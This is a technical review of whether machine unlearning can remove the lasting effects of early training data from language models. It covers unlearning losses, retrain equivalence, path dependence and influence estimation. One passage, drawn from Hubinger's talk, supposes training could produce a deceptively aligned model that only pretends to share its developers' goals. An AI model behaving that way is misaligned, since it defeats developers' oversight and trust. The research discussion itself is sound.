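# Can machine unlearning remove the lasting effects of early training data?

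## What unlearning is meant to remove, and two ways data influences a model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model already trained on it. Most current work concerns large language models, which are neural networks that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. These models have up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters.

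Such a model learns by gradient descent. The training program runs a small batch of text through the network and reads off the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a correct token given probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The program then computes the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. It moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction and repeats the process with the next batch. Every batch adjusts the same parameters, starting from the values that earlier batches left behind, so no example is stored separately where it could be deleted like a row in a database.

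People want to remove data from models for several reasons. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) starts from what language models can reveal, including social security numbers, passages from copyrighted novels, and help for someone stuck partway through making a biological weapon. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act provide for deletion on request, and *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) also includes Chinese law in this group. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers find prompts that get around the refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model without the dangerous knowledge has little to reveal when that happens. Developers may also want to undo the effect of mislabelled or deliberately poisoned examples.

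### The retrained model as the standard

The training set $D$ is divided into the forget set $D_f$, whose effect somebody wants removed, and the retain set $D_r$, which is everything else. The retrained model is a new model trained from scratch on $D_r$ alone. The forget set has no influence on it, but training it takes about as much compute as the original run, which is too much for routinely handling deletion requests for a large model. *PURGE* (2026), which proposes one of the many methods that need less compute, says a substitute must perform well on the retain set, behave as if the forget set had never been in training, and take less compute than retraining.

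Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, put a number on "behave as if". Let $\theta_u$ be the unlearned model, $\theta_r$ the retrained one, and $\mathrm{Pred}(\theta, x)$ a model's vector of predictions on input $x$. Over a test set of $m$ inputs, the distance between the two models is

$$d(\theta_u, \theta_r) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\| \mathrm{Pred}(\theta_u, x_i) - \mathrm{Pred}(\theta_r, x_i) \right\|_2^2$$

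and retrain equivalence holds when $d(\theta_u, \theta_r) \le \varepsilon$ for some small tolerance $\varepsilon$. This is a mean squared distance between outputs. Two models could satisfy it and still differ inside.

A stricter standard is to compare the parameters themselves. Training runs with different random seeds produce slightly different parameters, so *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) compares the distribution of models produced by unlearning with the distribution produced by retraining. Unlearning is exact if the two distributions are identical. For neural networks, all known ways to achieve this involve some retraining.

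TOFU is a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. When Shkabrii and colleagues asked about the parents of one such author, the original model answered, as in its training data, that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. The retrained model said they were a doctor and a military officer. It lacked the fact but could still produce a fluent, plausible, wrong answer.

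### The standard gradient-based methods

Practical methods fine-tune the finished model, which means continuing its training briefly on a small dataset with a new loss. In the formulas below, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the model's probability of answer $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the set written beneath it.

Gradient ascent runs training backwards, raising the loss on the forget set where training had lowered it. That amounts to minimising

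$$L_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

Gradient ascent is meant to roughly reverse the earlier gradient descent, but this loss has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues analyze a simple classifier in which an example the model already gets wrong keeps producing a gradient of constant size, so the parameters keep changing after the example has been unlearned. In their experiments on TOFU, the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its answers became gibberish.

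Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set as a counterweight, with $\lambda$ setting how much it counts:

$$L_{\mathrm{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy is negative preference optimization (NPO). It borrows from methods that tune a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rejected half:

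$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\beta$ is a hyperparameter. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by the weight $2\pi_\theta^\beta / (\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as unlearning makes the answer less likely. With $\beta = 1$, a hundredfold fall in probability reduces the weight to about 0.02. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

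Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object that the weight sits near 1 for every example at the start, whether the model had the answer by heart or barely knew it. Their variant, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides by the answer's length $|y|$ instead:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right)\right]$$

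(They allow a further margin term inside $\sigma$ and normally set it to zero.)

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the intermediate numbers that a text sets off inside the network. Write $\phi_\theta$ for the activations at a chosen layer, $u$ for a fixed random vector and $c$ for a scale. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a library that puts the common methods into one codebase, give a loss of this form:

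$$L_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\, \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i} \left\|\phi_\theta(x, y_{<i}) - c\,u\right\|_2^2 + \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\, \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i} \left\|\phi_\theta(x, y_{<i}) - \phi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x, y_{<i})\right\|_2^2$$

The first term drives every forget text towards the same meaningless point, and the second holds the activations on retain text where they were.

Yu and colleagues call unlearning local when it uses only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent is local, as are NPO and SimNPO in the bare form above. Gradient difference and RMU are not, because they include a retain term, which people often add to NPO and SimNPO in practice too.

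Fan and colleagues did so when they removed 5% of TOFU's authors from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They scored each method by forget quality, the p-value of a test for differences between the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set, where 1 is the best score. Gradient ascent and gradient difference scored below 10⁻⁸, NPO scored 0.79 and SimNPO scored 0.99. Despite its high forget quality, SimNPO did worse than the retrained model on retain-set questions, where the overlap between its answers and the correct ones was 0.54, compared with 0.97 for the retrained model. Yu and colleagues' measure would show a large difference between the two models if the test set included those questions.

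RMU can also remove too much. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a small model on the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them. RMU brought accuracy on those occupations close to chance, but it also cut accuracy on the same people's majors from 99% to 19%, which retraining without the occupations would not have done.

### Direct and scaffolding influence

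All these losses act on the model's current response to the forget examples, either the probability it assigns to an answer or the activations a text produces. This is appropriate for direct influence, such as that of an example containing a fact about a florist. The fact is the content of the example, the model can still state it, and lowering its probability goes some way towards removing it.

Data can also influence a model in a way that has little to do with the data's content. Suppose a model reads a great deal of Korean early in training and only English afterwards. The Korean text teaches it Korean words, and may also teach it things that hold for language generally, such as keeping track of a subject until its verb arrives or expecting an opened quotation to close. English training then builds on what the model has already learned. Many steps later, the model can no longer finish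 a Korean sentence, so the direct influence of the Korean text is gone. But if the model's English still relies on parts that the Korean text helped to form, that text also has a scaffolding influence, meaning an effect through internal structure that later learning built on. Testing the model in Korean would not reveal this influence.

The standard losses seem unlikely to remove an effect of that kind. Gradient ascent on the Korean text would lower probabilities that are already low by changing whichever parameters do so fastest, and nothing directs those changes towards the parts of the model that its English also uses. SimNPO would barely change the model, because it gives less weight to text that is already improbable. If some updates did damage the shared parts, the model's English would get worse, and a retain term on English would repair them, because it protects whatever helps the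 model on the retain set, regardless of which data produced it. This argument is based on the form of the losses and assumes that such scaffolding exists and lasts, which experiments would need to test.

### The counterfactual test

The test for what unlearning should remove is counterfactual. A structure in the model counts as an effect of the forget set only if a model retrained without that set lacks it. Suppose the forget set is Korean text, which helped the model learn to match subjects with verbs. A model that never read Korean would very likely learn this too, perhaps somewhat later, because English also has subjects and verbs. If the retrained model has the structure, there is nothing to remove, even if the Korean text built it in the original run.

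For direct influence, researchers already have a measure with this shape. Zhao and colleagues use the memorization score of an example $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, which compares models $f$ that a training procedure $A$ produces with and without it:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}\left[f(x_i) = y_i\right] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus i)}\left[f(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

An example scores 0.75 if models get it right 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise. Zhao and colleagues point out that when the score is near zero, the original model already treats the example much as a model retrained without it would, so unlearning it is trivial or unnecessary. In their image-classification experiments, such examples were easier to unlearn with most methods.

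Their reasoning covers the model's predictions on the example itself. An example could score zero and still have changed how the model handles something else. To test for scaffolding, the natural step is to replace "gets example $i$ right" with a measurement $s(\theta)$ of the structure in question, for instance how well a simple classifier can read a noun's grammatical number off the activations, and to remove the whole forget set at once:

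$$\Delta_s = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim A(D)}\left[s(\theta)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim A(D_r)}\left[s(\theta)\right]$$

The averages run over random seeds, because one pair of models can differ by luck.

Even then, someone has to decide whether to replace the forget set with other data when training the comparison model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses both approaches. In its language experiment, a small model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the forget set, while the comparison model trained only on the English. If the English-only model lacks some structure, the cause could be the absence of Korean or the fact that it trained on half as much text. In the arithmetic experiment, the forget set was multiplication and division problems, and the comparison model trained on extra English text in their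 place. Both models therefore trained for the same number of steps, which makes this design safer for questions about scaffolding.

### Privacy and capability

How much this matters depends on why the data must be removed. If the goal is privacy, the model should act as if it had never seen the data. Failing at the forgotten task doesn't prove that unlearning succeeded, and can even reveal that it took place. *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that learned to help with its owner's medical treatment and must show no sign of this to a visiting friend. If the robot's other skills would make it passable at the task, random performance reveals that it learned the task and was made to forget it. The unlearned model should therefore match what a model retrained without the data would do, including what that model would guess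 correctly.

Under the capability goal, the model should be unable to do something, such as give useful help with a pathogen. Lee and colleagues note that the forget set is then a curated sample of the unwanted ability and need not be part of the training data. Li and colleagues built WMDP, a benchmark of 4,157 multiple-choice questions, as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The aim is accuracy no better than guessing, which is 25%. Using an activation-steering method called CUT, they lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model also lost knowledge of introductory virology. That loss would be a failure if the goal were to match a retrained model, but a developer worried about weapons may well accept it.

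For privacy, the importance of leftover scaffolding depends on what an outsider can inspect. Liu and colleagues' strict definition assumes an adversary who can read the parameters, so any lasting trace counts, even a harmless one. Their looser definition assumes an adversary who sees only outputs, so a trace that changes no output doesn't count. A single person's records presumably leave little scaffolding in a model trained on much of the internet, while an entire language or scientific field is more likely to leave some.

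When the goal is to remove a capability, a trace matters if it supports the unwanted skill or lets the skill return quickly. Relearning tests try to measure how quickly it returns by briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model. Syntax that the model learned from Korean but now uses only for English could stay, because removing it would make the model less useful without making it safer. The counterfactual test can also be too lenient for this goal. If the retain set alone is enough to teach a dangerous skill, the retrained model has the skill too, so an unlearned model can satisfy retrain equivalence and still have it.

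## Three answers and where they disagree

Researchers hold three views on whether unlearning can remove the lasting effects of early training data. Some expect early data to leave structure in the model that later training keeps and unlearning does not remove. Others expect this structure to fade, or think other data would have produced it anyway. A third group objects to the goal itself, arguing that if the order of the training data affects the result, there is no single "model without this data" to aim for. Most of these arguments come from writing on unlearning or training in general, so applying them to structure left by early data takes some interpretation.

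### The effects persist

Every training batch adjusts the same parameters, so a network's abilities share structure instead of sitting in separate modules. Even something that looks like a single capability, such as writing Korean, relies on structure that also supports other abilities. Unlearning lowers its loss in the easiest way available, by breaking the link between a kind of prompt and its answer. The structure that produced the answer stays in place, and a little fine-tuning can reconnect it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that most methods that adjust a finished model leave the information recoverable from the network's middle layers.

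Training order matters to this argument because later features take earlier ones as input. In a simplified case, let $z$ be the values of some early features, and let $K$ later features each read $z$ through their own weights $v_k$ and make their own contribution $\ell_k$ to the loss. Once training has settled, changing $z$ by a small amount $\delta$ raises the total loss by about

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_k''\,(v_k \cdot \delta)^2$$

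where $\ell_k''$ measures how sharply $\ell_k$ curves. If a hundred later features use $z$ in the same way, the change costs a hundred times as much as it would with one. New training data will therefore mostly change how the network uses $z$ and leave $z$ itself alone. The calculation assumes that the weights $v_k$ stay fixed. If they change in step with $z$, the cost can be zero, so the strength of the argument depends on how easily training finds such coordinated changes.

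In a related proposal about individual examples, Pan, Ying and colleagues suggest in *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning* that examples a model learns quickly may act as an "implicit inductive prior", a built-in preference for some solutions that shapes what the model learns afterwards. Such examples might cause the loss to curve sharply in a few directions early on, which would later magnify their influence. They might also lead the network to arrange its features in a way that favors them.

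Their measurements support only part of this. In a small image classifier, the examples associated with the sharpest curvature were harder to forget (a correlation of 0.57), but they were also harder to learn (a correlation of −0.42 with ease of learning), whereas the first hypothesis predicts they would be easy to learn. Across the datasets, ease of learning was only weakly and inconsistently related to how hard examples were to remove.

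*Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models, proposes a narrower version of the persistence view. Low-level representations that form early become entrenched, and the network reuses them in modified form when its input changes. Later training more easily overwrites the higher-level representations built on them. If language models work the same way, the lasting structure from early training would be mostly confined to the early stages of processing.

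People who hold the persistence view tend to doubt that unlearning can work with little compute. Removing a piece of structure means rebuilding whatever depends on it, so the compute required should grow with the amount of structure involved. They put more hope in keeping the data out of training, in confining its effects to chosen parameters during training, or in distilling the model into a freshly initialised network, which Lee, Foote and colleagues propose. They argue from how networks learn and from the failures of existing methods, but no proof rules out an effective method that needs little compute.

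### The effects fade, or other data would have produced them

In 2022, writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, debated how much the result of training depends on the course it takes. They called this path dependence, and included the effects of random seeds and small changes in the training setup as well as the order of the data.

Evan Hubinger describes two extremes of path dependence in a talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?* When path dependence is high, training runs can produce very different models, and predicting the outcome requires working out what the network learns first and what that enables it to learn next. When path dependence is low, similar runs reach essentially the same simple solution whatever happened early on. Hubinger wanted to know whether training might produce a system that only pretends to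 share its developers' goals. Such a system would behave in training exactly like one that really shares them, so the answer depends on how training selects among models that behave alike.

Early training could determine the outcome in several ways. Once an early feature handles part of the task, the loss on that part is low, so there is little gradient to build an alternative. A network might also settle into one of several stable ways of representing the world and return to it after any small disturbance. Some computations need a series of steps that are useless on their own, so gradient descent may find them only if earlier training happened to produce those steps.

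Other mechanisms would erase the early history. A late transition can wipe out early circuits, which are groups of connected parts that perform a function together. The usual example is grokking, in which a network spends a long time only fitting its training examples and then switches to a general method. The data may also leave only one good way to represent something, so every run finds it. In a network with billions of parameters, paths of low loss may connect solutions that look very different, so the network isn't trapped at the first one it reaches. These paths are the coordinated changes that the calculation with fixed $v_k$ leaves out. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, also gradually erodes whatever the current data does not maintain.

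As evidence for low path dependence, Hubinger cites research by Mingard and colleagues. They found that gradient descent reaches a given model about as often as one would get it by drawing parameters at random and keeping only the draws that fit the data. On this picture, training resembles Bayesian updating. That procedure starts with a probability $p(\theta)$ for each possible setting of the parameters and multiplies it by the probability that $\theta$ gives to each training example:

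$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{x \in D} p(x \mid \theta)$$

A product is the same in any order, so the order of the data would leave no trace. Deleting the forget set would only require dividing out its share:

$$p(\theta \mid D_r) \propto \frac{p(\theta \mid D)}{p(D_f \mid \theta)}$$

In this ideal case, removing the forget set does not require the retain set. But a trained network is a single draw from $p(\theta \mid D)$ and provides little information about the rest of the distribution, so the formula cannot be used directly as an unlearning method.

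Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but took both possibilities seriously and allowed for a range of cases in between. Some language models fine-tuned on identical data generalised very differently, which was evidence for high path dependence. Others stayed agnostic and expected the answer to vary with the task and the type of network. It may also vary with the stage of training, and a comment on *Speculation on path dependance in large language models* lists evidence about fine-tuning separately from evidence about pretraining, the long first stage on general text.

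*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) later compared a random ordering of pretraining data with three orderings based on linguistic measures. The models went through the same sequence of training phases under all four orderings, but models that share these phases can still develop different structure.

Agreement between runs with different random seeds does not settle the question for unlearning either. Even if nearly all seeds lead to the same solution, leaving out a large body of text or moving it to another point in training might lead to a different one. Removing a forget set is the same kind of systematic change to the training data.

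The other half of this position holds even if the early structure never fades. A feature can last throughout training without counting as an effect of the forget set if other data would have produced it too. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that are usually both called unlearning. "Untraining" removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set. "Unlearning", in the paper's narrower sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent, including what the model learned about it from other data. Untraining a few pictures of circles changes very little if the training set has many others.

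For very general abilities, even the second goal becomes unclear. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, the ability to find outlines in images. Many different images can teach it, so there may be no natural subset of the training data to leave out. Much of a language model's early structure is presumably like this, since almost any text can teach a network that an open quotation mark needs a closing one.

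The argument gets weaker as the forget set grows. Triantafillou and colleagues use cross-influence, which measures how much including example $i$ in training changes a model's chance of getting example $j$ right. If a million Korean documents all teach the same thing, each has a cross-influence near zero because the other 999,999 remain, but leaving out all of them could make a large difference.

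By the same reasoning, an unlearning method can remove too much. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) argues that nobody can unlearn a randomly chosen forget set without degrading the model, because such a set is statistically the same as fresh data from the same source. Retraining without a small random sample would barely degrade the model, so a method that degrades it noticeably has removed more than retraining would.

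*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) similarly argues that suppressing answers can make an unlearned model differ from a retrained one. Suppose, for example, that the retrained model gives a set of answers a total probability of 0.30 because the retain set supports them, and that unlearning holds this total to at most 0.05. The two models' totals then differ by at least 0.25. Suppressing a narrower set of answers reduces this error but may let the model reveal the forgotten content in other words.

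Someone who accepts all this can attribute any remaining gap to crude methods, which are improving. SimNPO, for example, achieves high forget quality on TOFU, but that score compares only outputs on the forget set, so it is weak evidence about the network's internal structure.

### The target is badly posed

Developers train language models in stages, such as pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training, and the order of the stages affects the model. Whoever carries out the unlearning may have only the finished model and the forget set. Yu and colleagues prove, for a simple linear model, that if two models are trained on the same data in different orders, applying the same local method to both makes their predictions diverge until at most one can match the retrained model. They conclude that retrain equivalence is ill-posed for local methods and that researchers should rethink the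 goal of unlearning when the training history is unavailable.

A developer with complete records could still define a target by repeating every stage in its original order without the forget set. The difficulty is therefore missing information, some of which may be in the model. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a language model's activations encode how recently it trained on something, and that a simple linear readout can recover this. An unlearning method might be able to use this information.

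In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) raise an objection that would hold even with complete records. They show that, for standard models and datasets, each training batch containing a forget example can be replaced with a batch that lacks the example but produces almost the same gradient. The same parameters could therefore have come from training with or without the example, so no one can prove from the parameters alone that it has been removed. Thudi and colleagues argue that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, which an outsider would have to audit.

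However, their substitute batches are carefully chosen, so they show only that some training run without the example could have produced the model. This is a much weaker result than showing that an ordinary run would have produced it. Comparing the model with the whole distribution of retrained models partly answers this objection, but requires many more training runs.

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) question whether retraining gives people what they want. Someone has to decide what goes in the forget set. A developer who wants a model to forget Spiderman could delete every copyrighted image of the character but leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far too much. Retraining also doesn't guarantee what the model will output. A model that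 has never seen one person's medical records may still infer that person's condition from similar people's records and a few details in the prompt.

These objections are reasons to judge removal by what people can still do with the model or extract from it. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls for tests showing that little of the target's influence remains, that the model is still useful, and that little else has changed. It also allows for repeating the tests after later updates. A developer can run such tests without knowing the training order.

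Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give the main defence of the retrained model as the standard in *Position*. They imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another company's model. Unlearning could stop the model from reproducing those solutions but leave it just as good at mathematics, and tests on the original problems would not detect the remaining improvement. Under the retraining standard, unlearning must remove that improvement if a model retrained without the solutions lacks it. The same condition would apply to scaffolding influence. Yoon and colleagues accept that other goals, such as making a model refuse dangerous requests, are worthwhile, but want them called something other than unlearning.

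They also answer the complaint that retraining a large model costs too much, arguing that a definition can be right even if nobody can afford to apply it exactly, and that researchers can use a stand-in if they state what it approximates. One stand-in they suggest is the strongest saved copy of the model from before it trained on the forget set. That could work well for data added during fine-tuning, but for data from the first days of pretraining, the saved copy would be an almost untrained network.

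### Where evidence could decide

The most basic disagreement is over whether early influence lasts. Experiments on critical periods test this by disturbing a network's early training, continuing with normal data for a long time, and checking whether the damage remains. Measuring an example's influence only at the end of training could miss its early role. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing methods treat the influence of one example on another as fixed, although networks learn in stages and the pattern of influence changes from one stage to the next.

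If early influence lasts, it may or may not be specific to the forget set. Two researchers could find the same early feature in a model and still disagree about this, and only the counterfactual test can show which one is right.

Gradients computed on the forget set may not reach structure left by early training, since they reflect only the model's current response to that data. Anyone who expects better loss functions to close the gap has to explain how a method that relies on these gradients would find that structure. Yu and colleagues also argue that a method that works on one model may fail on another with a different training history.

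Methods that go beyond these gradients might do better, whether they use the retain set, distil the model into a new network, or prepare for deletion during training. On the persistence view, they will work to the extent that they replace the old structure or prevent it from forming. Relearning tests can check this. If the unlearned model relearns the forgotten material faster than the retrained model learns it, some influence of the forget set probably remains, even if the two models gave the same answers before the test.

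## How an example can shape a model after its own gradient has faded

By the end of training, the gradient on an early example may be close to zero because the model already predicts the example well. The example may still strongly affect the final model, because every later update started from weights it had changed.

### Removing an example from a single step

Suppose an example $z$ is in the batch at step $t$, and we repeat the run with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order, but leave $z$ out of that one batch. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, call the resulting change in the loss on a test example the trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence of $z$. This influence is specific to one run, not averaged over possible runs.

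Let $\theta_k$ be the weights of the original run at step $k$, $\theta'_k$ those of the altered run, $\eta_k$ the step size, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss on $z$ at step $t$. The two runs are identical until step $t$. There the original run moves by an extra $-\eta_t g_t$, so

$$\theta'_{t+1} - \theta_{t+1} = \eta_t\, g_t$$

exactly. After that, both runs train on the same batches but compute their gradients at slightly different weights. The two gradients differ by about $H_k(\theta'_k - \theta_k)$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the batch loss curves. Subtracting one update from the other gives

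$$\theta'_{k+1} - \theta_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta_k H_k)(\theta'_k - \theta_k),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each later step multiplies the gap by another such matrix, so at the end of training, after $T$ steps,

$$\theta'_T - \theta_T \approx (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{t+1} H_{t+1})\; \eta_t\, g_t.$$

The dot product of this vector with the gradient of the test loss at the final weights estimates the influence. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) introduced the formula to find training examples that make a model worse.

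The only gradient on $z$ in the formula is the one from step $t$, so the gradient on $z$ at the end of training could be exactly zero without changing the result. Later data affects the result only through the curvature matrices.

Even a network with just 4,810 weights has a Hessian with 23 million entries. Hara and colleagues avoid building these matrices. They start from the gradient of the test loss and apply the training steps in reverse, which only requires the product of each Hessian with a single vector. One backward pass scores every training example, but it needs the weights and batches from every step, so someone who has only the finished model and the forget set cannot run it.

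### Three things that can happen to an early change

If the Hessian stayed constant, we could treat each direction in weight space separately. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, one step multiplies the change by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so $n$ steps multiply it by $(1-\eta\lambda)^n$.

Where the loss on later data curves upwards, the change decays. With $\eta\lambda = 0.01$, each step removes 1% of what is left, and after 1,000 steps a fraction of only 0.00004 remains. The later data fixes the best value in this direction, and training returns to it from wherever the early example left the weights. (This requires $\eta\lambda$ to be below 2. With larger steps, each correction overshoots by more than the error it corrects.)

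Where the loss is flat, $\lambda$ is zero and the change stays at full size however long training lasts.

The change grows where the loss curves downwards, as on top of a ridge. With $\eta\lambda = -0.01$, it is about 145 times as large after 500 steps. Two runs that start close together near the top can end up on opposite sides of the ridge, so a tiny early change can determine which solution the model reaches.

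Wang and colleagues show how later data produces the decay. They replace each Hessian with the sum of $g g^\top$ over the examples in the batch, where $g$ is an example's gradient. The effect of an early example then equals its own original step minus a contribution from every later example, weighted by how similar the two gradients are. In their illustration, an early document about quantum computing loses more of its influence when many similar documents follow it than when few do, because the later documents teach the model the same things.

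However, this substitution rules out growth because a sum of such terms never has negative curvature. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar substitution, partly because negative curvature can make the calculation numerically unstable. Both methods may therefore underestimate the influence of early examples whose effects grew.

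In a real network the curvature changes at every step, so the lasting effect of an early change depends on the product of the matrices from all the steps. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, computed this product over the whole of training for a network with 4,810 weights that classifies small images of digits. Training magnified changes to the starting weights along about 500 directions, shrank them along about 750, and left them almost unchanged along roughly 3,000.

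The untouched changes had almost no effect on predictions for ordinary test images, but they altered predictions for white noise and for images with inverted colours. When Belrose and Scherlis let the network train only along these directions, it needed about 4,000 of them to learn. Gradients on ordinary digit images therefore seem to have little effect along these directions. If larger networks are similar, an early example that resembles the later data would have lasting effects mainly through the magnified directions. One that is very unlike the later data might leave larger changes in the flat directions, and these would mostly affect predictions for unusual inputs.

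*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) proves a related result for a model that learns tasks one after another, with a penalty of strength $a$ for moving away from its previous weights. The paper's upper bound on the remaining effect of a deleted task is multiplied by $a/(a+\mu)$ with each later task, where $\mu$ is a lower bound on the curvature. With $a = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the upper bound falls to under 1% of its original value after 50 tasks. With $\mu = -0.1$, it grows about 190-fold over the same 50 tasks, though the effect itself may not grow.

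Hu and colleagues also use a product over later tasks, along with curvature information saved during training, to correct the weights after a deletion request. They tested this on image classification, training only the last three layers of the network. The corrected weights ended up 0.009 from the retrained weights, compared with 0.084 when they relied on later training alone to remove the deleted data's influence.

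### What the classical influence function leaves out

The older way to estimate the effect of removing an example is the influence function, which comes from statistics. It assumes that training has reached a unique best solution $\theta^*$ and estimates how far that solution would move:

$$\theta^*_{-z} - \theta^* \approx \frac{1}{N} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\theta^*, z)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss, and $\nabla\ell(\theta^*, z)$ is the gradient on $z$. The Hessian and gradient are both evaluated at the final weights, so the score doesn't depend on when the model saw the example. Wang and colleagues point out that two identical examples always get the same score, even if one came in the first batch and the other in the last.

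They tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, retraining it while leaving out one example at a time. In one version they removed the example only from the last of three passes through the data, and in the other from all three. The influence function gave the same scores in both cases, and its scores correlated very weakly with the true effects. Their own estimate, based on the product formula, correlated strongly with the true effects.

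Bae and colleagues work out when the two approaches agree. Suppose the curvature and the gradient on $z$ stay constant for $K$ steps. Adding up the average contribution from every step then gives, apart from the factor $1/N$, a multiplier of

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda)^K}{\lambda}$$

for a direction with curvature $\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.1$, $K = 100$ and $\lambda = 1$, this is almost exactly 1, the same as the classical multiplier $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the classical multiplier is 1,000 but the sum is only about 10, because 100 steps cannot move the weights very far in such a flat direction.

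The classical formula has a further problem when a model is trained in stages. If the model learned Korean first and then English, the formula treats the final weights as optimal for both languages, which they are not if the model has lost its Korean. Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, divides training into segments and estimates the average curvature in each from a few saved copies of the model. It then multiplies the effect of a first-stage example by the factor by which the second stage shrinks it. Little of a Korean example's effect would remain in directions where the English loss curves steeply.

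### Where the first-order estimate fails

The product formula is a straight-line approximation. It measures the rate at which the outcome changes as an example's weight in training drops slightly below 1, and applies that rate all the way to 0.

Differentiating through the whole of training can predict the effect of removing data very accurately. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact first-order derivative and uses it to predict a model's losses after a random 1% of the training data is removed. The predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the true losses for an image classifier and 0.97 for a 2-billion-parameter language model during fine-tuning. But the method requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data's weights changes the derivative only slightly, and Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures are not. Removing a random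 1% also leaves plenty of similar data in place, unlike removing every Korean document.

Theory gives limited reassurance about longer runs. Hara and colleagues prove a fixed limit on the error when the loss curves upwards everywhere, but for losses like those of neural networks, their limit grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues prove a limit that does not depend on the number of steps, but they assume that the step sizes shrink so quickly that their total stays bounded, which means that extra steps add little training. They also assume that the curvature of the loss, including any negative curvature, fades during training.

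Experiments on small language models suggest that the problem is real. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text and arithmetic and applied the same exact derivative. In an 86-million-parameter model, the quantity carried backwards through training grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, or roughly tenfold every 500 steps. Over 30,518 steps it became too large for the computer to represent, and 44.7% of the influence scores were unusable. Capping the growth produced finite scores, but these predicted the results of retraining barely better than chance. Predictions over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model were good, with rank correlations typically between 0.86 and 0.99.

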